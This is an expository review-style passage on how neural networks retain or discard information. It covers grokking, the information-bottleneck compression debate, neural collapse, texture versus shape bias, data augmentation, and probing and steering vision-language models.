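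It is less clear whether the account extends to other operations. *A Toy Model of Universality* generalised the angle-adding algorithm to tasks such as combining two reorderings into one, but a later analysis of networks trained under the same conditions found a different mechanism. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that their method covers both.

### Circles in language models

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that three mid-sized language models represent numbers as helices, which combine circles with a straight line, and add them with the clock method. The models had not been trained specifically on addition.

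*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) finds that Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, uses ordinary base-10 addition even for cyclic concepts such as months, so the circles need not match the cycle in the question. In one layer, 28 neurons compute the sum using circular features. To steer the model towards a different answer by changing these features, the researchers had to amplify the change tenfold, which suggests that later layers also draw on other information.

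Whether a model forms circles can depend on how it receives numbers. In *Convergent Evolution* (2026), models learned addition from scratch. When long numbers were split into chunks, the model had to compute each chunk of the answer as a sum modulo 1,000, and circles formed. When each number was a single symbol, several strategies worked, and the representation varied with the optimiser.

The delay is harder to study in language models, because their training text has no clean division into seen and unseen examples of a task. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) approximates one by sorting grammar examples by what the model had been exposed to in its training text. Accuracy rose first on the exposed examples and later on the others. That fits a control experiment by Nanda and colleagues on adding five-digit numbers. A small transformer that saw new sums at every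 step showed no delay, while one that kept seeing the same 700 sums memorised them first and generalised later.

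## Whether networks delete information as they learn

The networks that learned to add with a remainder still held detail in their hidden layers that they didn't need for the answer. One influential theory predicts that networks discard more than this. According to the theory, a deep network first learns to fit its examples, then spends most of its training deleting what it doesn't need, and this deletion is why it does well on new examples. Researchers have argued about the theory since 2017, largely because the quantity it depends on is hard to measure.

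### The information plane

The theory builds on the information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby and two colleagues introduced in 1999. Let x be the input, y the right answer and z the representation. The best representation is the one that minimises

I(x; z) − β I(z; y)

The first term is the number of bits z keeps about the input, and I(z; y) is the number of bits it gives about the answer. The constant β sets how many bits about the input we are willing to keep to gain one bit about the answer.

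In the earlier example of the four coloured shapes, when the task is to name the shape, the merged representation keeps 1 bit about the item and gives 1 bit about the shape, so the objective is 1 − β. The objective is 2 − β for the factorised representation and 0 for a representation that is the same for all four items. Discarding everything is best if β is below 1, and merging is best if β is above 1. The factorised representation is never best, because it always keeps an extra bit about the colour.

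The information plane is a graph with I(x; z) on the horizontal axis and I(z; y) on the vertical axis. The merged representation lies at (1, 1) and the factorised one at (2, 1). Nothing can lie above the diagonal, because all of z's information about the answer comes from the input. The ratio of I(z; y) to I(x; z) is therefore at most 1. It is 1 for the merged representation and 0.5 for the factorised one. As a network trains, each layer traces a path on this graph, moving up when it gains information about the answer and left when it loses information about the input.

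The graph doesn't distinguish the scrambled representation from the factorised one, because both lie at the same point. A ratio of 1 also doesn't mean that a representation holds everything the task needs. If the task is to name both shape and colour, the factorised representation moves to (2, 2) and the merged one stays at (1, 1). Both then have a ratio of 1, but the merged one doesn't contain the colour.

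### Two phases, and a dispute about them

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, plotted these paths for small networks. The inputs were the 4,096 patterns of twelve zeros and ones, so each carried 12 bits. The answer was yes or no, and its probability depended only on which of 64 groups the pattern belonged to, so at least half of the 12 bits were irrelevant. The networks used tanh, which levels off at −1 and 1. To estimate mutual information, the researchers divided each unit's output range into 30 equal bins and treated two representations as identical if each unit's output fell in the same bin in both.

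The layers gained information about the answer during the first few hundred passes through the training data, then lost information about the input over thousands more. Fifty networks with different initial weights changed in a similar way.

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby traced the second phase, compression, to randomness in training. Each update uses a small random batch of examples. At first, different batches changed the weights in mostly similar ways. After about 350 passes through the examples, little error remained, the changes mostly differed from batch to batch, and the weights began to wander among settings that fit the examples about equally well. They argued that this wandering erases irrelevant detail and is largely why networks avoid overfitting, where a network fits its training examples but does badly on new ones. But when they trained on only 5 per cent of the patterns, compression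 also removed information about the answer, which fits their argument poorly.

In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019, first presented in 2018), Saxe, Bansal and colleagues ran the same code with ReLU in place of tanh. With ReLU, information about the input rose throughout training. They found the same contrast between tanh and ReLU in larger networks that read handwritten digits, using a different estimator. The tanh networks still compressed when the researchers removed the randomness from the updates by computing each one from all the training examples.

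The two original researchers replied that weak estimates had hidden the compression in ReLU networks. In *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019) supported the idea that the estimator matters by reporting compression with methods that adjust to the range of a network's activity.

### One unit, counted three ways

Estimating mutual information is a problem here because these networks are deterministic, so the same input always produces the same representation. If every input gets a different representation, the representation identifies the input completely, even when the representations lie close together. The true mutual information then equals all the information in the input, and training cannot change it.

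A single unit can show how an estimate changes even when the true mutual information does not. Suppose the unit receives −3, −1, 1 or 3, equally often, multiplies this by a weight and applies tanh. The input carries 2 bits, and the four outputs always differ, so the true mutual information is 2 bits at every weight. The table gives the estimates for this unit from coarse and fine bins, and for a ReLU unit from 100 bins covering its full output range, 0 to 15. Weights usually grow during training, so reading down the table is a little like following the unit as it learns.

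| Weight | tanh, 30 bins | tanh, a million bins | ReLU, 100 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 bit | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| 0.1 | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0.81 bits |
| 1 | 2 bits | 2 bits | 1.5 bits |
| 5 | 1 bit | 2 bits | 1.5 bits |

With 30 bins, the estimate of the tanh unit's mutual information rises and then falls, although the unit never deletes information. At a weight of 5, inputs of 1 and 3 both give outputs above 0.9999, which land in the same bin. The ReLU unit does delete information, because it outputs 0 for both −3 and −1. Its estimate never falls, and its true mutual information is 1.5 bits at every weight.

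Full-sized networks behave much the same way. When Saxe and colleagues used bins as fine as the computer's number format, most layers stayed at 12 bits of information about the input, and only a few compressed, near the very end of training. Compression also disappeared from most layers when they spaced the bins evenly along the weighted sum instead of the tanh output. If the inputs can vary continuously, the true amount of information is usually infinite.

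Adding noise to the representation makes the value finite, but the value then depends on the scale of the activity. Suppose a linear unit has incoming and outgoing weights of 1. Changing them to 10 and 0.1 doesn't change the network's output. But if the input and the noise added to the hidden unit both follow a standard normal distribution, the measured information rises from 0.5 to 3.3 bits. Saxe and colleagues use this kind of rescaling to show that two networks can compute the same function, and so generalise identically, but differ in measured compression.

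### Clusters instead of bits

The binned estimates do respond to a real change. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) identified it in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* by adding a small amount of random noise to every hidden unit's output during both training and use. Later layers then actually cannot distinguish two representations that are much closer together than the size of the noise, so the mutual information is finite and changes with the weights.

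Networks that read handwritten digits made about 50 errors on held-out images both without noise and with a noise level of 0.05, but about 2,200 at a level of 0.5. During training, information about the input fell in some of the noisy networks and not in others. Whenever it changed, it tracked how tightly the representations clustered. Networks without noise also clustered inputs of the same class, and Goldfeld and colleagues showed that the binned estimate had been measuring this clustering. In image classifiers, the clusters can become so tight that differences within a class nearly vanish.

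Clustering resembles merging but can be reversible. If a network's representations of two red squares of different sizes move very close together, a later layer can still magnify the difference between them, unless noise or rounding has obscured it.

Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, propose changing the quantity being measured instead of the estimator. Their measure is based on synergy, the information that features give together but not separately. For example, we can't tell whether an item belongs to the category "red square or blue circle" from its shape or colour alone, but we can from both. Across five nonlinearities, the standard binned measure showed compression only for tanh, while theirs showed it for all five. A fall in their measure is not the same as a loss of information about the input, so the result doesn't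 support the original claim that networks delete detail.

### Compression and performance on new examples

Saxe and colleagues found every combination of compression and generalisation.

| | Did well on new examples | Overfitted |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed | tanh network, original set-up | tanh network, 30% of the data |
| Did not compress | ReLU network; linear network | linear network in conditions that favour overfitting |

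So a fall in total information about the input, as these methods measure it, is neither necessary nor sufficient for doing well on new examples. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020), a review, also concludes that the relationship is not simple. But Westphal and colleagues point to theoretical work that formally relates information about the input to limits on how much worse a network does on new examples than on its training examples. These limits cover the worst case, so a network that keeps a lot of information may still do far better than its limit.

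One further experiment explains why forgetting seems as though it ought to help. Saxe and colleagues gave a linear network 100 inputs, of which 30 affected the answer and 70 were pure noise. Its total information about the inputs showed no compression phase. Its information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose at first and then fell, while its information about the other 30 grew. The network was learning to ignore what didn't matter, but a graph of the total would have hidden this. The forgetting also happened alongside the fitting, with no separate phase. (The calculation assumes added noise, so "forgetting" here means that the irrelevant inputs' effect on the hidden layer became small compared with that noise.)

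Total compression is therefore a poor test of abstraction. A system can come to depend less on irrelevant detail while its total information rises. It can also compress by losing information the task needs, as the networks trained on 5 per cent of the patterns did.

### Pretraining as forgetting

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Is Forgetting*, revived the two-phase theory for large language models. They studied pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Counting bins separately for every unit would take too much memory in models this large, so they used a softer kind of binning.

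Their estimator ignores the length of each representation and uses only its direction. It picks 100 random directions, measures how closely the representation points along each one, and converts the results into 100 shares that add up to 1. Averaging these shares over many tokens gives a distribution whose entropy is high if the representations point in many different directions. The mutual information with a label is this entropy minus the average entropy among tokens with the same label. Conklin and colleagues divide by the largest possible entropy and average over the layers, so their results are on a scale from 0 to 1, not in bits.

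Ideally, x would be all the text up to a given point and y all the text after it. But most long passages occur only once, so nobody can estimate how a model represents them on average. The researchers instead used n-grams, runs of one to four tokens. At the token level, x is the current token and y is the next one. At the trigram level, x is the current token and the two before it, and y is the three tokens that follow.

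They also simplified the bound by using the diagonal, where the two quantities are equal, because computing the best possible trade-off became intractable for vocabularies of more than about 50,000 tokens. They call the ratio I(z; y)/I(x; z) optimality. The true limit may lie below the diagonal, so even a perfect representation could have a ratio below 1. Some four-token estimates appeared to cross the diagonal, which is impossible for the true values. They attribute this to sparse data.

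They then used 10,000 samples of web text to track OLMo2 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights), across its saved checkpoints. Information about the following text rose early in training. Then, as the model's prediction error levelled off, information about the input slowly fell and the ratio moved towards 1. This second phase took up most of pretraining. The pattern held on two other collections of text and with 50 reference directions instead of 100.

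The 32-billion-parameter model in the same family followed a similar path. The 1-billion-parameter model completed the first phase, then oscillated and drifted slowly away from the bound. SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model from another family, also did not approach the bound.

Size alone does not explain the failures. In the Pythia family, the 1.4-billion-parameter model compressed late in training, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was still expanding. Both had trained on about 300 billion tokens, compared with 4 trillion for the small OLMo2 model. Conklin and colleagues suggest that a model needs enough parameters for the complexity of its data, and that the larger Pythia model had not trained long enough.

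Each of these trajectories follows a single model with a fixed architecture, so training must have caused the change, but it is less clear that the change is deletion. The estimator is a form of binning, so it can register clustering even when the model still holds every distinction. The token-level figure can also fall because a model has gained detail. If a model starts to represent "bank" differently in "river bank" and "savings bank", its representations of that token point in more varied directions. The token then predicts the representation less well, and the measured information about the input can fall. The comparison between models fits this reading, since in the better models a smaller share of the information was about the current token and a larger share was about the tokens just before it. At the trigram level, though, information about both the input and the output fell late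 in training, and it is unclear whether longer context explains that too.

### Does the ratio predict ability?

Conklin and colleagues compared 47 finished models from six families on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following. The table gives rank correlations between the token-level measures and the average score.

| Measure | Correlation with benchmark average |
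|---|---|
| Information about the input | −0.38 |
| Information about the following text | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Ratio of the two | 0.52 |

The ratio predicted performance moderately well, even though the researchers measured it on general web text rather than the benchmark questions. It did not predict how well models followed precise instructions (0.07). These results are better evidence for the theory than those from the small tanh networks, because they cover models that people use. But models from the same family have much in common, and newer models may differ from older ones in data and training recipe as well as in compression. A stronger test would change the compression of one model and check whether its scores changed too. The researchers suggest using the ratio to choose when to stop training, but have not yet tried it.

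The same paper reports a stronger correlation for a separate measure that is easily confused with this one. The researchers took prompts with two possible replies and measured how much information a model's representations held about which reply human raters had preferred. Across the 47 models, this preference information correlated with the benchmark average at 0.76. The measure covers only this one distinction, so it doesn't show how much other information a model has discarded. Training after pretraining increased preference information in the Llama family, but in the Gemma family it did so consistently only in the latest release. The preferred replies were often more relevant or correct, which may be why the measure also predicted scores in mathematics and factual knowledge.

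### Rebuilding what a layer received

Another way to look for deletion is to try to rebuild a layer's input from its output. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, did this for nine networks trained to classify photographs. At each layer, they passed small patches of the layer's input through the layer and trained a linear decoder to rebuild each patch from the output. They define recoverability as R², the share of the patches' variation that the decoder reproduces.

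For the coloured shapes, suppose the input is two numbers, s for shape and c for colour. A layer that merges colours passes on only s, so its recoverability is 0.5. A layer that factorises shape and colour scores 1. A layer that outputs the scrambled pair also scores 0.5 with a linear decoder, although it has lost no information and a more flexible decoder could score 1. Low recoverability can therefore mean that information is hard to extract rather than missing, and Spiridonov and colleagues treat their figures for narrow layers as lower bounds.

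In seven of the nine networks, recoverability fell from about 1 in the first layer to between 0.1 and 0.4 in the last, excluding layers that process only one position at a time. Most of this depended on how much each layer had to compress its input. The researchers measured this compression by dividing the number of directions that account for 98 per cent of the variation in the patches by the number of output channels. Differences in compression explain why four layers of one network scored differently despite having the same nominal dimensions.

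| Layer, in order | Directions per output channel | Recoverability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 6.8 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 7.6 | 0.38 |

To separate the effects of architecture and learning, they replaced each layer's weights with random ones and rebuilt the same patches. They did this for the nine networks and for four more trained on small images. In 10 of the 13, the trained weights preserved less of the input than random weights did. But the differences were small. The average difference ranged from −0.103 to +0.039, and in four networks its size was under 0.01, about as much as the choice of decoder can change the result. So in these networks, the architecture mostly determines how much of the input a single layer preserves, and training usually reduces that amount slightly.

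Training influences which information gets through a layer more than how much. A layer's weights pick out certain directions in the input and stretch each one by some amount. Giving a random layer the trained directions raised recoverability in 11 of the 13 networks. Giving it the trained amounts of stretching lowered recoverability in all 13, as did matching how often each trained unit is active. These effects partly cancel, so training can change a layer substantially even when the net difference in recoverability is close to zero.

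The comparison shows only what learning does within one layer, because the random layer receives patches that the earlier, trained layers have already processed. In one design, the last layer's recoverability was 0.98 when the network had learned 10 categories and 0.75 when it had learned 100. The gap was almost the same with random weights in that layer, so it came from the patches. Earlier layers may have already reduced the 10-category images to a few directions, leaving little for the last layer to discard. R² also counts all variation equally, whether or not it matters for the answer, so the results don't show whether the discarded detail was irrelevant.

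### What a one-word answer gives away

If networks deleted irrelevant detail thoroughly, little of it should survive to the output. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues tested this in *What do your logits know?* (2026), using three models that take both images and text. They showed each model a computer-drawn scene with three to ten objects and asked a question such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image?" They requested a one-word reply, which carries at most 1 bit.

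Before producing a token, a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The researchers trained linear probes to recover details of the scene from the models' hidden layers and from their highest logits. The table gives results for one of the models, Qwen3-VL-8B. Colour and size refer to the object in the question, and the last column gives the average error in the predicted number of other objects.

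| Probe reads | Colour | Size | Error in number of other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 12% | 50% | 2.00 |
| Best hidden layer | 85% | 89% | 0.60 |
| Top 2 logits | 14% | 56% | 1.78 |
| Top 30–40 logits | 84% | 73% | 1.51 |
| Top 500–600 logits | 85% | 87% | 0.84 |

The top two logits, for "yes" and "no", revealed little about the scene beyond the answer and how much the researchers had blurred the image, which can affect the answer. A few dozen logits revealed the object's colour almost as well as the hidden layers did. Probes recovered the object's colour or size more accurately when the question mentioned it, but they also did well when it didn't, so the model was favouring relevant detail without removing the rest. Results were similar for the other two models and for ordinary photographs.

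The architecture may be part of the explanation. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total that passes through the whole network, so detail from early layers can survive unless a later layer cancels it. The training goal matters too. Fedzechkina and colleagues point out that the information bottleneck needs a fixed target, while a general-purpose model may have to answer a follow-up question about any part of the image. A detail that is irrelevant to one question, such as the size of a sphere, may therefore be relevant to the next.

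These results are compatible with the compression that Conklin and colleagues report, because a coarse average over directions can fall while a probe trained for one property still detects a small but consistent difference. The results also do not show that the surplus detail affects the model's answers.

Outsiders can also recover the surplus detail. Some companies that sell access to language models let users see the top 20 logits for each token. When Fedzechkina and colleagues gave probes only the top 20 logits from Qwen3-VL-8B, the probes recovered the object's colour 48 per cent of the time, four times the rate expected by chance. In a separate test, probes did better than chance after training on as few as 100 queries, and their accuracy began to level off at around 5,000.

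## Image classifiers that discard too much or the wrong things

The image-and-text models that Fedzechkina and colleagues probed kept far more detail about a scene than a yes-or-no answer needs. A network that learns only to sort photographs into a fixed list of categories can instead discard such detail. Goldfeld and colleagues saw such networks cluster the images of each class together, and the clustering becomes extreme with longer training.

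### One point for each class

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three standard image networks on seven datasets and continued after the networks classified practically every training image correctly. The loss could still fall as the networks became more confident. During this phase, the outputs of the final hidden layer settled into a very regular pattern, which they call neural collapse. The outputs for images of the same class converged on their class average. The class averages became equally distant from the overall average and spread out around it as evenly as possible. The output weights for each class lined up with that class's average, so the network ended up assigning each image to the class with the nearest average.

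The even spread determines the angles between the class averages. If C class averages each have length 1, sum to zero and have the same cosine q between every pair, then the squared length of their sum is C + C(C − 1)q = 0, so q = −1/(C − 1). With three classes, such as cats, dogs and cars, the cosine is −1/2 and the averages form an equilateral triangle, for example with corners at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87).

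To track the convergence within classes, Papyan and colleagues used

NC1 = tr(Σ_W Σ_B⁺)/C

where Σ_W is the covariance of images around their class average, Σ_B is the covariance of the class averages, and ⁺ marks a kind of inverse that works even when the averages don't fill the space. In the triangle, if images scatter around their average with standard deviation σ in both directions, NC1 is 4σ²/3. It falls from 0.33 to 0.0033 as σ shrinks from 0.5 to 0.05. The boundary between two classes is 0.87 from each average, so it goes from 1.7 standard deviations away to 17, and a little noise no longer changes the answer.

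Merging within each class is now complete, so the final layer no longer distinguishes a tabby from a Siamese. Cats are also no closer to dogs than to cars. This network keeps two directions for three classes, and Johnston and Fusi's networks kept one after learning a single yes-or-no question.

The way people write the labels also affects how a network arranges what it learns. Suppose a network must sort the four coloured shapes into four unrelated classes, "red square", "blue square" and so on. Full collapse puts them at the corners of a tetrahedron, whereas separate labels for shape and colour favour a square, even though both sets of labels carry the same 2 bits. With the tetrahedron, a probe for shape trained on one colour no longer carries over to the other.

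Papyan and colleagues found that the extra training usually improved accuracy on test images, by a median of 0.35 percentage points, and made networks harder to fool with tiny changes to an image. But two of the three networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, got worse. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reported that the collapse did not extend to test images, and that in several settings, networks that collapsed more in training did worse on test images and on new tasks.

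### What collapse costs on new labels

Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, compared nine training losses. For each, they trained eight copies of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, on ImageNet. They then trained linear probes on the final hidden layer to sort other collections, such as dishes of food or models of car. They measured class separation as

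R² = 1 − (average distance within a class)/(average distance overall)

using one minus the cosine as the distance, so complete collapse gives 1. The table shows four of the losses, with accuracy in per cent.

| Training loss | ImageNet | Class separation | Food | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax (the standard) | 77.0 | 0.35 | 74.6 | 60.3 |
| Sigmoid | 77.9 | 0.43 | 73.4 | 56.1 |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | 0.64 | 62.0 | 36.7 |
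| Squared error | 77.2 | 0.85 | 39.8 | 15.3 |

Across all nine losses, greater class separation went with lower average accuracy on the new collections (rank correlation −0.93). Sigmoid and cosine softmax did equally well on ImageNet but were 19 points apart on cars, so measuring ImageNet accuracy would not reveal this drop in accuracy.

Losses differ from one another in many ways, so Kornblith and colleagues also varied only the temperature of one loss, cosine softmax. This loss scores each class by the cosine between the image's features and the class's direction, divided by the temperature. For the right class to get a probability of one half when the other 999 classes have equal scores, its cosine must exceed theirs by about 0.07 at a temperature of 0.01, and by about 0.55 at 0.08. A higher temperature therefore forces images closer to their class direction. As the temperature rose from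 0.02 to 0.08, ImageNet accuracy barely changed (77.0 to 77.6 per cent), but class separation rose from 0.36 to 0.77 and accuracy on flower species fell from 91.2 to 63.2 per cent.

High separation helped when the probe had to relearn the original ImageNet categories from fewer examples. Kornblith and colleagues conclude that such networks overfit to the training classes, not to the training images. The losses mainly changed the last few layers. When the researchers retrained whole networks on the new collections, average accuracy was 86.2 per cent for softmax, 85.1 for cosine softmax and 85.6 for squared error. Much of the detail missing from the final layer must therefore still have been available in earlier layers, or been easy to relearn.

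More recent work tries to cause collapse in one layer and prevent it in another. In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) added a term to the loss that pushes each image's representation away from its nearest neighbour in the encoder, the main body of the network. They placed a projector after the encoder, made of two layers with frozen weights that encourage collapse. They trained on 100 ImageNet categories and tested on eight other collections. The table's last column gives the share of unfamiliar images the network accepts as familiar when its threshold accepts 95 per cent of the familiar ones.

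| Layer of VGG17 | NC1 | Errors on new categories | Unfamiliar images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 2.18 | 42% | 88% |
| Projector | 0.39 | 66% | 65% |

The collapsed layer is better for detecting that an image belongs to none of the known classes, but worse for identifying what it shows. Compared with an ordinary VGG17, the method cut errors on new categories from 49.5 to 41.9 per cent. For a small vision transformer, errors were essentially unchanged, going from 52.68 to 52.63 per cent. Part of the gain in VGG17 came from a different way of normalising activity, since errors were 52.0 per cent with the usual one.

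Collapse is still common. *Reliable Neural Collapse Approximation for Open-World Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) found that pretrained classifiers had collapsed on their own datasets. Whether this hurts transfer is less settled than the experiments above suggest. *When Tabular Foundation Models Transfer Across Modalities* (2026) cites work by Galanti and colleagues in which collapse carried over to new classes and helped transfer, and work by Li and colleagues in which limiting it during pretraining helped. Both findings could hold if the effect depends on how well the old classes cover the distinctions among the new ones. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) offers a compromise for networks trained without labels, where images of a class need to collapse only along the directions that the decision uses. Cats could still vary by breed along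 other directions, so this is closer to factorising than to merging.

### A cat with an elephant's skin

A network can also keep plenty of detail but rely on the wrong part of it. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, 2018) made 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People and four convolutional networks assigned each image to one of 16 categories. The shape score is the number of answers that match the shape, divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture.

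People scored 95.9 per cent. ResNet-50 scored 22.1, VGG-16 17.2, GoogLeNet 31.2 and AlexNet 42.9. To ResNet-50, the cat was an Indian elephant.

Texture predicts the category in ImageNet, so it was not a nuisance by the statistical definition, and these networks made no mistake by relying on it in training. A version of ResNet-50 limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show most outlines, still had the right category among its top five predictions for 70 per cent of ImageNet photographs. Texture was a shortcut, because it predicted the category in training but failed on images where texture and shape indicated different categories. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, argued that many failures of deep learning share this cause, and pointed to related problems in animals and students.

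*What shapes feature representations?* (2020) found that when several features predict the label, networks rely most on the one that a probe can most easily decode before training, sometimes over a more reliable one. This can happen even in a linear model. Suppose texture agrees with the right answer in 90 per cent of images (a correlation of 0.8) and shape in all of them (a correlation of 1), but texture is three times as strong in the input. If the model's weights start at zero, each grows in proportion to its feature's strength times that correlation, which is 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 for texture and 1 × 1 = 1 for shape. A feature's effect on the output is its weight times its strength, so texture at first counts 7.2 times as much as shape.

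With a squared-error loss and enough training, the linear model would correct this, since the error reaches zero only when the model relies on shape alone. According to *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), networks with a hidden layer of ReLU units do not fully correct it. The study varied how predictive and how available a feature was independently, and found that deep nonlinear networks relied on available features more than the statistics justified. The neglected features often remain in the network, and probes in the 2020 experiments could still partly decode them, so a network that ignores shape may still encode it.

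### Was it texture?

Later studies have challenged the cat-and-elephant test. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the borrowed texture fills the background as well as the object, and includes bits of outline. People also answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing only the background texture raised ordinary networks' shape scores about as much as special training for shape had.

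Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time from ordinary photographs. They smoothed away texture, or cut the image into a grid and shuffled the pieces. Shuffling a 3 by 3 grid mainly disrupts the overall outline, while shuffling a 6 by 6 grid also breaks up local shapes such as an ear or a wheel. The table shows the share of the original accuracy that remained after each change.

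| | Texture smoothed | 3 by 3 shuffle | 6 by 6 shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% |
| CLIP | 95% | 96% | 76% |

The older kind of network depended most on local shape. CLIP, which learns from images paired with captions, came closest to people. The columns are not quite comparable because, by the researchers' own measures and at nearly the same settings, smoothing left about half of the texture while the finer shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. The experiment shows that these networks can classify images without much of their texture, but it is weaker evidence that shape matters more to them than texture.

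Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, also object to the score. A network that recognises 8 per cent of shapes and 2 per cent of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80 and 20. They made cleaner images of each cue and measured how highly a network ranks the right category for each among all its categories. ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.49 on this test, close to no preference, compared with 0.77 on the old one. Among versions of ResNet-50 with different training, those that responded more strongly to both cues were also more accurate on ImageNet. The new test measures what a network can recognise, which is slightly different from which cue it follows when the two conflict.

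OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and DINOv2, which learns from images without captions, both preferred shape on the new test. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) finds that guidance from language shifts classifiers from texture towards shape, but the DINOv2 result suggests that models can also learn to prefer shape without language. The preference for texture now seems to come from particular training methods and data rather than being a fixed trait of convolutional networks.

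### Choosing in advance what to ignore

If a network relies on the wrong detail, designers can scramble that detail during training. This is data augmentation, which alters training images in ways that are not supposed to change the right answer. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the category. Training on these images raised ResNet-50's shape score from 22 to 81 per cent but lowered its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 76.1 to 60.2 per cent. Training on both sets and then finishing on the ordinary one brought accuracy to 76.7 per cent.

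Repainting images treats texture as irrelevant, which is reasonable for cats but not for every subject. Burgert and colleagues trained the same kind of network on aerial and satellite images, where fields and housing estates differ mainly in surface pattern, and found that smoothing the texture reduced accuracy on all five collections. In most cases, networks trained on medical images depended more on colour.

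Contrastive training has no labels, so it relies even more heavily on augmentation to determine which images the network should treat as alike. It makes two altered copies of each image, such as by cropping and recolouring, and trains the network to give them similar representations while keeping those of different images apart. With the coloured shapes, recolouring would pull the red square and the blue square together, producing the merged representation.

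Two crops of one photograph usually share the same mix of colours, so a network could match them by colour and never learn what the object is. *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* (2020) describes this as colour suppressing the competing feature of object class. Recolouring the crops prevents the network from matching them this way, but some later tasks depend on colour. In *Improving Transferability of Representations via Augmentation-Aware Self-Supervision* (2021), networks trained with stronger colour changes had representations that held less information about colour and did worse at identifying flowers and food.

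*Planckian Jitter* (2022) found that the best colour changes to use in training depended on the later task. A contrastive network trained with the usual recolouring reached 59.9 per cent accuracy on small photographs of 100 kinds of object, but only 30.0 per cent on 102 kinds of flower. Removing the recolouring lowered accuracy on the objects. Milder, more realistic colour changes gave better results on the flowers than either the usual recolouring or none, but they did not beat the usual recolouring on the objects.

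Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, avoided choosing which image alterations a network should ignore. Their network has a shared body and several outputs, each of which ignores every alteration except one, so one output can keep colour while another discards it. Using all the outputs together worked best on every task they tried. Somebody has to draw up the list of alterations, though, and people still adjust such lists by hand. *Self-Supervised Learning of Plant Image Representations* (2026) drops blurring and greyscale, which remove details that distinguish plant species, and replaces them with changes that reduce the number of colour levels or shift and stretch the image.

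### Asking a model to look at something else

With vision-language models, which take an image and a written question, the user could state what is relevant. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) found that prompts could shift such models between relying on shape and relying on texture to some extent, and that with a neutral prompt they behaved much as if asked about shape.

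*Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) tested current open models on seven other conflicts. Each image combined two or three objects, for example side by side, one in front of another, or one as the coarse blur and another as the fine detail. The models and a large group of people chose the best description from 16 options. When the coarse blur and fine detail showed different objects, people followed the coarse pattern 79.5 per cent of the time, and no model exceeded 61.0 per cent. When a written word contradicted the pictured object, the smallest Qwen3.5 model chose the object in 29.4 per cent of cases, people in 67.5 per cent, and the largest Qwen3.5 model in 96.5 per cent.

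The researchers then tried to direct two of the models, Qwen3.5-9B and InternVL3.5-8B, to each part of the image. They searched for the best prompt for each part and also trained steering tokens, 32 extra vectors that enter the model's vision network alongside the image while all the model's weights stay fixed. The table gives the range of success across both models and all the parts in a conflict. The probe column gives the best accuracy of linear probes at any layer, and chance is about 6 per cent.

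| Conflict | Linear probe | Best prompt | Steering tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 96–99% | 100% | 99–100% |
| Object or written word | 96–99% | 97–99% | 98–100% |
| Foreground or background | at most 86% | 55–68% | 97–99% |
| Coarse or fine pattern | at most 72% | 48–68% | 87–99% |
| Red, green or blue channel | at most 49% | 15–57% | 17–86% |

Prompts worked where a probe could already read both objects, and mostly failed where it could not. A prompt can only select from what the vision network passes on. The steering tokens change what it passes on, and with them the same fixed weights could extract the background object or the coarse pattern almost perfectly. So for these two conflicts, the information was recoverable but not ready to use. However, the tokens must be trained separately for each cue, and they did little for the red and blue channels.

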